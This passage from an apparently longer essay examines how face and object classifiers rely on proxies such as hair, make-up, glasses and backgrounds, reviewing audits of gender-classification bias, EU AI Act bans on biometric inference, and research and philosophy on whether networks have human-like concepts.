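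"Short" is also a coarse category. It could mean closely cropped hair in one group and chin-length hair in the other, in which case hair would explain more than the calculation suggests.

Finally, Muthukumar and colleagues trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. With one set of features, the classifiers were right for 82% of darker-skinned women and 98% of lighter-skinned women, so a gap can arise even when hair isn't visible. IBM's classifier may still have used hair, since the new classifiers were trained without it.

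The researchers suspected differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, together with make-up, which celebrities in the training pictures wear more of than most people do. As evidence, they searched for the smallest part of each picture that a network would still classify as female or male. For women, this part often included reddish lips and prominent cheeks. But they used a different network for this search, which classified only 70.5% of darker-skinned women correctly, and highlighting the lips doesn't show whether the network relied on their shape or on lipstick.

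### Synthetic faces that differ in one attribute

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, who were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, a seller of face analysis, used a generator to vary skin tone, hair length and apparent gender separately in synthetic faces. Each set of eight faces covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and a male or female appearance. Such edits can change other things too, so five people rated each picture for each attribute, and the researchers used those ratings instead of the generator's intended values. After removing unrealistic faces, ambiguous ones and children, they had 5,335 pictures.

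They tested two networks of their own, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced collection. On real parliamentary portraits, both did significantly worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the synthetic faces, error rates were higher for short-haired women than for long-haired women, while changing the skin tone had no consistent effect. In a regression on all the ratings, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age affected the errors, but skin tone had a negligible effect.

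When the generator changed one attribute, it often changed another too. It often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably explains why long hair didn't increase errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, which might hide a real effect of skin tone. Nobody had rated the earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for them.

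Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on real portraits to hair length, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that hair length isn't the cause. Both could be right about their own classifiers, because a network given the whole head can rely on hair, while one given only the face may rely on lips or make-up and fail on many of the same women. The two teams also seem to have defined "short" differently. Muthukumar and colleagues classed nearly half of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits as short-haired, while Balakrishnan and colleagues report almost none.

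The two studies agree that skin tone has little direct effect, which changes the remedy. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend more training pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. The errors still harm the same people, since a darker-skinned woman misclassified as a man gets the same wrong answer whether her skin, her hair or her lack of lipstick caused it.

### Recent audits

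Hairstyles still lead newer systems to misjudge gender. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented, were paid and reported their own pronouns. On these pictures, CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyles didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

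CLIP's errors are probably not due to missing information. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of CLIP and similar models, and most identified gender with about 99.9% accuracy on one face collection. The collections differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that CLIP encodes more about gender than it uses when matching a picture to a written label.

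Whether face analysis works better on women or men depends on the task. Xiang and colleagues found that face detectors, which only have to locate a face, did better on women. Baldness was a major reason for one detector's gap. Models that match two pictures of the same person did worse on women, whose hairstyles varied more. The researchers suggest making these models robust to hairstyle, which would avoid collecting more pictures of groups that are already heavily surveilled.

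*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that handle pictures, sound and video. On one collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the gender of 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men. Each group had 120 pictures, so the difference is seven errors against one and could be due to chance. Gemma 3n, a smaller Google model, was slightly more accurate on women (99.2%) than on men (98.3%). These figures combine all skin tones, so they don't show whether the gap in *Gender Shades* has closed. In matching faces, Gemini did worst on Asian women (80.1%) and equally well on Black women and white men (94.5% for both).

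Gender errors can also fall mainly on men. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested commercial services from Amazon and Clarifai. Both identified 85% of the men with Down syndrome as men, compared with 94% and 97% of the men in a control group. Amazon's service made no gender errors on the women with Down syndrome.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested three widely used classifiers on faces made by image generators. The classifiers misclassified women more often than men, especially women generated from prompts with negative words such as "unattractive" or "unhappy". But a generated face has no gender, so an error here is only a mismatch with the word in the prompt. The generator may have drawn an "unattractive woman" with features that people would also read as male. Ratings by people, like those Balakrishnan and colleagues collected,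 would distinguish the generator's stereotypes from the classifier's errors.

### Blond hair and the "male" label

Classifiers of other facial features can also use gender as a proxy, which may be why standard networks trained on CelebA do so badly on blond men. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, tried to measure how far such a network looks for gender when its task is to identify hair colour. They made a heat map of the areas that affected the score for each label, scaled every map so that its values summed to 1, and compared it with the map for "male". If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two maps' values at the same position, the overlap score is

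Σ*m*₁*m*₂ / Σ((*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2)²,

summed over all positions. Identical maps score 1, and maps with nothing in common score 0. Suppose the "blond" map puts 0.8 of its weight on the hair and 0.2 on the eyes, while the "male" map puts 0.2 on the hair, 0.5 on the eyes and 0.3 on the mouth. The score is then 0.26/0.395, or about 0.66.

The average score over the test pictures was 0.72 for "blond hair" and 0.65 for "wavy hair", although the network's predictions for the two were similarly correlated with its predictions for "male". The highest score, 0.94, was for "wearing lipstick". The network detected lipstick using the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, nearly the same areas it used for "male". Such a network would probably do badly on men who wear lipstick.

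Serianni and colleagues then retrained the networks on datasets with weaker or stronger correlations between hair and gender. The overlap for wavy hair rose and fell with the correlation, while the overlap for blond hair stayed the same. They infer that something unlabelled connects blond hair with gender, and warn that rebalancing the data may therefore not work well. But Kirichenko and colleagues nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on blond hair by retraining the last layer on balanced groups, so rebalancing can greatly reduce the errors. Some of the overlap could also arise without any reliance on gender, since eyebrows are real evidence of hair colour.

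The method can give false alarms because, like any heat map, it shows only which parts of an image a network uses. "Eyeglasses" had an overlap score of 0.86 with "male", although the two labels were only weakly correlated, because both depend on the area around the eyes. When the researchers trained a network only on people with glasses, it identified "male" mostly from the mouth. A high overlap is therefore a reason to suspect that a network relies on one attribute to identify another, and changing the hair or the apparent gender in a picture would test this.

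### What the gender labels record

A more basic problem, which equal error rates would not fix, is that the labels may not record gender. This is a problem of construct validity, as with the criminality labels. Serianni and colleagues note that it's unclear what standard CelebA's creators used for "male". Buolamwini and Gebru assigned labels from names, titles and appearance, and say that two categories don't capture the complexities of gender. Os Keyes argued in 2018 that research on automatic gender recognition mostly treats gender as binary, fixed and visible in the body.

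An audit can't detect a classifier's mistakes if the annotators made the same ones. Suppose annotators label 10% of the short-haired women in a collection as men, and the classifier mislabels the same women. Its measured accuracy would be 100% in every group, but in the earlier example the labels would be wrong for 7% of the women in group A and 3% of those in group B.

According to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), Scheuerman and colleagues found in 2019 that commercial face analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. Changing the training pictures cannot fix the second problem, because a service whose only labels are "male" and "female" is wrong about every non-binary person.

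One reply is to define "gender" more modestly, as Balakrishnan and colleagues do, as a casual observer's report of how a face looks. Their five raters mostly agreed, so this can be measured, and it is enough for some uses. For example, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, to test whether image generators favour men. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of 8,100 generated pictures of people at work as men. The people in the pictures don't exist, so any stereotype about who does which job can only lie in how they look.

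DeepFace may have inflated the share of men, since it was one of the three classifiers that misread generated women in the study by Doh and colleagues. But if the true split were even and DeepFace made no errors on men, it would have to label 53% of the women as men to produce that share. An error that large is very unlikely, because a person who checked 50 of the pictures agreed with DeepFace on 48.

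The reply fails when a decision depends on a person's gender rather than on how others perceive it. For example, a program that controls entry to a women's changing room would exclude some women because strangers don't perceive them as women, even if it predicted those perceptions perfectly. Xiang and colleagues avoided guessing by asking participants for their pronouns, which are more public and less sensitive than gender identity. That works for a test collection, but a shop's camera system has no way to collect pronouns from the people it films.

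### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some of these inferences. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that categorise people by using biometric data to infer their sexual orientation or sex life, their race, their political views, their religious or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that sorts people by their assumed sexual orientation. The wording reproduced by Taylor Wessing (2023), another law firm, exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This appears to let auditors label a test collection by race.

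Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace* lists prohibited uses including emotion recognition during recruitment and monitoring employees' faces in meetings to assess their engagement. Detecting fatigue in drivers is allowed. A third ban, on predicting crime, covers some uses of the criminality classifiers. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of police predicting criminal behaviour solely from biometric data such as facial features, without a human assessment based on verifiable facts.

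These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Freshfields notes that they bind companies that use a system as well as those that supply it. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, added another ban on 2 December 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. That ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so it doesn't change what a classifier may infer from a face.

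The ban on inferring sexual orientation depends on the kind of data used and the trait inferred, so it applies to a face classifier whether the cue is a jaw or a pair of glasses. A company can't defend its product by showing that it relies only on grooming. The summarised wording also doesn't require the inference to be accurate. A program that ignored the person and guessed from a rainbow flag on the wall might fall outside the ban, because a flag isn't biometric data.

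Article 5(1)(g) doesn't list gender or personality, so its ban doesn't stop a company from selling a gender classifier that fails on a third of darker-skinned women, or a program that scores applicants' conscientiousness from their photographs, though other laws may.

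## Human categories and whether a proxy can amount to a concept

The tests described so far judge classifiers against human categories without examining those categories. For example, a classifier fails if it doesn't label a cow on a beach as a cow, because people would. Psychologists can also measure how people organise their categories, and researchers have applied the same measurements to networks. People use proxies too, which makes the comparison less one-sided.

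### The odd one out

Suppose someone sees a dog, a green lizard and a fern and has to pick the odd one out. A person who judges by kind will pick the fern, and a person who judges by colour will pick the dog. Millions of answers about different triples reveal which properties people use and how much each one counts.

To recover these properties, researchers give each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The chance that people treat objects *i* and *j* as the pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

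exp(*sᵢⱼ*) / [exp(*sᵢⱼ*) + exp(*sᵢₖ*) + exp(*sⱼₖ*)].

A fitting procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula predicts the recorded choices, while keeping most of the numbers near zero. Each position in the list is a dimension, and researchers name it by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

Suppose the first dimension is "animal" and the second is "green", and the dog is (2, 0), the lizard (2, 1) and the fern (0, 2). The similarities are 4 for dog and lizard, 2 for lizard and fern, and 0 for dog and fern, so the fern is the odd one out 87% of the time. If the dog is instead (1, 0) and the lizard (1, 2), the dog is the odd one out 94% of the time. Only the weights of the properties differ between the two cases.

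Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, fitted such dimensions to 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. They also simulated 20 million choices for VGG-16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, by treating the two pictures with the most similar internal activity as the pair. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who didn't know the source of each dimension, sorted them into visual (such as "round"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed and unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16 and the other networks tested. The visual bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions.

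Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in content. The network had one that looked like "animal", but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Photographs of animals often include cages, so the network may have partly used cages as a proxy for animals, though a texture that mesh shares with fur or scales would also explain the high scores.

Some of the difference between people and networks may come from the odd-one-out question, which invites people to think about what the objects are, whereas VGG-16 learned only to name them. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may also recognise objects mainly by how they look. Their result therefore shows that the network organises similarity between objects differently from people, but it doesn't show that the network recognises cows by the wrong cues.

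### Teaching a network what belongs together

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared people's and neural networks' choices of the odd one out among three pictures. When the pictures showed broadly different things, a vision transformer trained to classify matched the majority's choice 36% of the time (chance is 33%), and the best of the other networks reached 57%. When the choice depended on the boundary between two categories, networks trained to classify pictures or to match them with captions agreed with the majority 82% to 94% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (89%). Other networks did worse, including one trained to write captions, which scored 70%.

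Training on labels should produce this pattern, because the loss rewards a network for separating lizards from ferns and from dogs but doesn't depend on which of the two ends up closer to lizards. In the vision transformer, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background.

To correct this, the researchers adjusted a large model's internal activity to fit human choices. They used the adjusted model to label many more triples of ImageNet pictures, then trained other networks on those labels. On the broad comparisons, the retrained networks matched the majority's choice 66% to 69% of the time. This can exceed the 62% agreement among people because a majority's choice is less erratic than an individual's. The retrained networks also placed lizards closer to other animals, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs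 that networks tend to misclassify.

So information about how people group things can help a network classify difficult pictures. This doesn't show that the retrained networks stopped using backgrounds. Testing that would require images that recombine objects and backgrounds.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better ordinary vision networks, or slightly better, but much worse than the retrained ones. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on human choices accompanied by written reasons. All three then predicted 56% to 57% of 453,642 new choices. People's own inconsistency limits any model to about 67% on data of this kind. A language model wrote the reasons after being given the dimension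 that best explained each choice, so a model can learn to repeat them and still choose on another basis. *Aligned Machine* (2026) also reports only moderate agreement between people's comparisons and current models that convert pictures and text into lists of numbers. Agreement depended more on the kind of comparison than on the model.

Networks share some human-like structure. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for dimensions that recur across 162 networks. Raters judged 80% of the most widely shared dimensions to be at least partly semantic, but could find no meaning in 78% of the least shared. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices, and the other half predicted 37%. But the unshared dimensions contributed just as much to a network's overall pattern of similarities,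 so the part that people can't interpret is substantial.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds that networks whose broad similarities match people's also have internal features that are easier for people to interpret. This helps auditors, but similarity alone can't establish that a network recognises anything. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5's choices to derive dimensions that aligned strongly with human ones. ChatGPT-3.5 handles only text, so a system can place cows near horses and far from boats, much as people do, without being able to find a cow in any photograph.

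### Pictures that only the network recognises

A different comparison starts from the changes that a network ignores. In colour science, metamers are lights with different compositions that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They took a photograph *x*₀, recorded the activity *f*(*x*₀) at one stage of a network, and then adjusted the pixels of a noise picture *x* to minimise

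‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*₀)‖.

When this is close to zero, the later stages receive almost the same input for both pictures, so the network gives both the same label.

Every useful classifier treats some different inputs as equivalent. A unit that adds two pixel values gives 8 for 3 and 5 and also for 8 and 0, and a cow detector has to ignore where in the frame the cow stands. To test whether people ignore the same changes as the networks, Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the pictures into 16 categories. People could recognise pictures matched at early stages, but they were close to chance on pictures matched at the latest stages of ten standard networks. Many of these pictures looked like noise.

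The network still classifies the picture as "cow" though nobody can see a cow in it, so it fails the second test of a concept, that the score should drop when the concept is removed. A preference for texture doesn't explain this failure, because networks trained to depend less on texture produced equally unrecognisable pictures. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, helped considerably but didn't solve the problem. Other networks usually failed to recognise the pictures too, so much of what each standard network ignored was specific to that network.

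Feather and colleagues' search may exaggerate how strange the equivalents are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used another search method and found late-stage equivalents that were much easier to recognise, although the observers in that comparison were other networks. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample all the equivalents evenly. The unrecognisable ones would still exist, but it is unclear how typical they are. A network can also have these equivalents and still classify ordinary photographs well, because ordinary photographs don't look like noise.

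People may have private equivalents of the same sort, but nobody can check by running the procedure on a brain, because it needs a record of every unit's activity. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) instead tested people with generated scenes. They were more likely to judge a generated scene the same as the original when its high-level content matched, which is at least an error one would expect from someone who had understood the scene. However, the best predictor of their judgements was a similarity measure that had itself been trained on human judgements.

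### People use proxies too

People rely on proxies for many of the concepts they have, so relying on a proxy doesn't mean lacking the concept. De La Mare, Taylor and Lee (2024), in *Belief in Gender Role Stereotypes Moderates the Use of Gender Typicality Cues*, showed 283 people 80 faces, half of them very typical for their gender and half very atypical. By the published estimates, an average participant would call about 39% of the atypical faces non-heterosexual and 22% of the typical ones. The figures are 42% and 19% for participants whose belief in gender roles is one standard deviation above average, and 37% and 26% for those one standard deviation below. Belief had the same influence in a second experiment with more varied faces.

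The human judges in Wang and Kosinski's study did only slightly better than chance, so this cue is no more reliable for people than glasses are for a network. People also recognise objects faster when the objects are in their usual settings.

People, unlike classifiers, may be able to correct themselves. De La Mare and colleagues describe an experiment by Stern and colleagues (2013) in which liberals relied on gender typicality less than conservatives did and took longer to answer. The difference disappeared when participants had to do another task at the same time. This suggests that everyone started from the stereotype and some people then adjusted, although De La Mare and colleagues say the finding needs further research. Stern and colleagues also didn't tell participants that the cue was misleading.

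A proper test would show people and models the same pictures twice, with a warning about the cue the second time. The nearest evidence for current models comes from Alzahrani and colleagues, who tested them on altered animals and objects and found that a warning about unusual counts helped only slightly. An ordinary image classifier can't receive a warning, so researchers have to retrain it, as Fel and colleagues did when they penalised reliance on backgrounds.

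Discarding a proxy also helps only if a better cue is available. Someone who stops assuming that birds have two legs can count the legs in the picture. But a photograph offers no better cue to a man's sexual orientation than how feminine he looks, so the sensible response to discarding that cue is to decline to answer. People can do that because they know that sexual orientation concerns attraction and that a man's own account of it is better evidence than his face. Philosophers disagree about how much of this knowledge, which is separate from the cue, a concept requires.

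### Doing a concept's work

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues in four steps that networks have something that functions as a concept without being one.

1. A concept is a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with other concepts. The parrot Alex met a modest version of this standard by answering questions about whether unfamiliar objects had the same colour or shape.
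2. Some structures inside networks do the same job as a concept in particular tasks. When researchers switched off the "tree" units in an image generator, trees disappeared from its pictures.
3. These structures fail after small changes that wouldn't trouble anyone with the concept, and they have meaningless connections. Faint noise can change a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", and the generator had units that added greyish smudges to its pictures.
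4. Learned correlations between patterns of pixels therefore explain the network's behaviour better than concepts do.

Boge calls such a structure a *functional concept proxy*. It plays the same causal role as a concept throughout some set of tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. This differs from the earlier sense of "proxy", which referred to cues in the picture such as grass and glasses. A functional concept proxy is inside the network, and one for "cow" could respond only to horns and ears.

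The third step is the easiest to challenge. A painter with an unsteady hand may smudge a picture of a bedroom and still know what a bed is, so the smudges could reflect poor drawing. People also fail to apply their concepts in some conditions, such as when telling a cow from a horse on a dark night, so failing at some tasks can't be enough to show that a network lacks a concept. Boge's better argument is about the kind of failure. If a police officer didn't recognise a wanted man because he wore a little make-up, nobody would say the officer just had an unusual concept of the man.

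Boge also argues that training a network to minimise one loss leaves it little ability to add new connections to a category. This applies well to a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but less clearly to a vision-language model, which can take new information about cows from a conversation and use it in the next answer. Boge expects the case that systems have real concepts to become stronger as they combine more kinds of input.

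### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Boge also discusses another interpretation of the panda's faint noise. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are easy to fool because they use patterns that really do predict the label. Training rewards any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny change to the pixels reverses them, which changes the network's answer.

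In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of, say, dogs so slightly that people still saw dogs but a network classified them as cats. They labelled the altered pictures "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures mislabelled in this way. The new network recognised unaltered pictures of cats well above chance, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about cats.

But "real" here means that the pattern holds on new pictures from the same source, which can also be true of grass and traces of file compression. Buckner, in a 2020 paper that Boge cites, therefore divides predictive patterns that people can't interpret into artefacts and patterns inherent in the data that only non-human processing can detect. Testing on pictures from other cameras and websites would help to separate the two, because a pattern in the coats of cattle should still hold there and a trace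 of one camera shouldn't.

If a pattern survives, people may be able to learn something from it. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem arises when a network succeeds for a good reason that nobody has a concept for. In one study, a network learned to predict the motion of a pendulum using three internal units. One tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could identify the first two because they already knew which quantities to plot them against. If a unit had tracked an undiscovered quantity, they would have had a number that helped make good predictions but no explanation of what it represented.

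### Referring to cows through imperfect cues

In causal theories of meaning, what a word refers to does not depend on how well a particular user can recognize it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, but he argued that the word "elm" still referred to elms when he used it, because other speakers could tell them apart. By the same reasoning, a classifier's label "cow" refers to cows because the people who read it use the word that way. This does not settle whether anything inside the classifier refers to cows.

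Jerry Fodor proposed in the 1980s that an internal state refers to cows if cows trigger it and other things trigger it only because cows do. A horse at dusk can trigger a farmer's "cow" state, but only because it looks like a cow and cows trigger that state. If a classifier applies the label "cow" by detecting only grass, cows trigger its "cow" state only because they stand on grass, so by Fodor's criterion that state refers to grass.

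Ruth Millikan and others instead use a mechanism's history to determine what it represents. A frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, but evolution kept the mechanism because it caught food, so on this view it represents food. Training kept the grass detector because its output matched the label "cow", which suggests that it represents cows, though badly. Critics reply that the frog's history fits "small dark thing" just as well as "food". Likewise, if cows and grass always appear together in the training pictures, the training history can't settle whether the detector represents cows or grass.

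### A beach, a painting and a pair of glasses

Suppose a classifier calls a cow on a beach a boat. On Boge's view, its internal structure functioned as a concept in pastures but not on the beach. On Millikan's view, the classifier has made a mistake about a cow. On Fodor's view, if it detects only grass, it has correctly registered that there is no grass. Ilyas and colleagues could add that grass was a real predictor in the training pictures, and that a faint pattern in the cow's coat might still predict the label on sand. All of them can accept the experimental result that the classifier's answer changed with the background.

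The accounts divide differently over a cow in an oil painting. Brushstrokes replace the fine texture of the coat, so a classifier that relied on that texture may fail, even though real cows have it and the classifier would have passed the beach test. Boge could treat the failure as a missing connection between cows and pictures of cows. For a causal theory, it matters that no cow stood in front of a camera and that the painter may have invented this one. The people who chose the label have to decide whether "cow" covers depictions before anyone can count the answer as an error.

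In the third case, a man's score for being gay falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when he changes his glasses, though his sexual orientation hasn't changed. If gay and straight men differ in their taste in glasses, orientation may affect the pixels through an object he can take off, and the score may predict orientation better than chance. A score that depends only on glasses refers to glasses under Fodor's criterion. Under Millikan's, the training labels are some reason to say it refers to orientation. It falls well short of a concept by Boge's standard, because nothing connects it to attraction or relationships.

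Experiments can test much of what these accounts disagree about. Researchers can change only the glasses, test a faint pattern on pictures from new cameras, or tell a model that a cue is misleading and see whether its answers improve. If all these tests showed that a classifier detected only grass, people could still disagree over whether it has a very poor concept of a cow or none, but that disagreement would be about the word "concept". If reliable sorting in one setting is enough, an automatic door has a concept of a person. The stricter usage is safer in practice, because someone who hears that a classifier has the concept "cow" will expect it to recognize cows on a beach.
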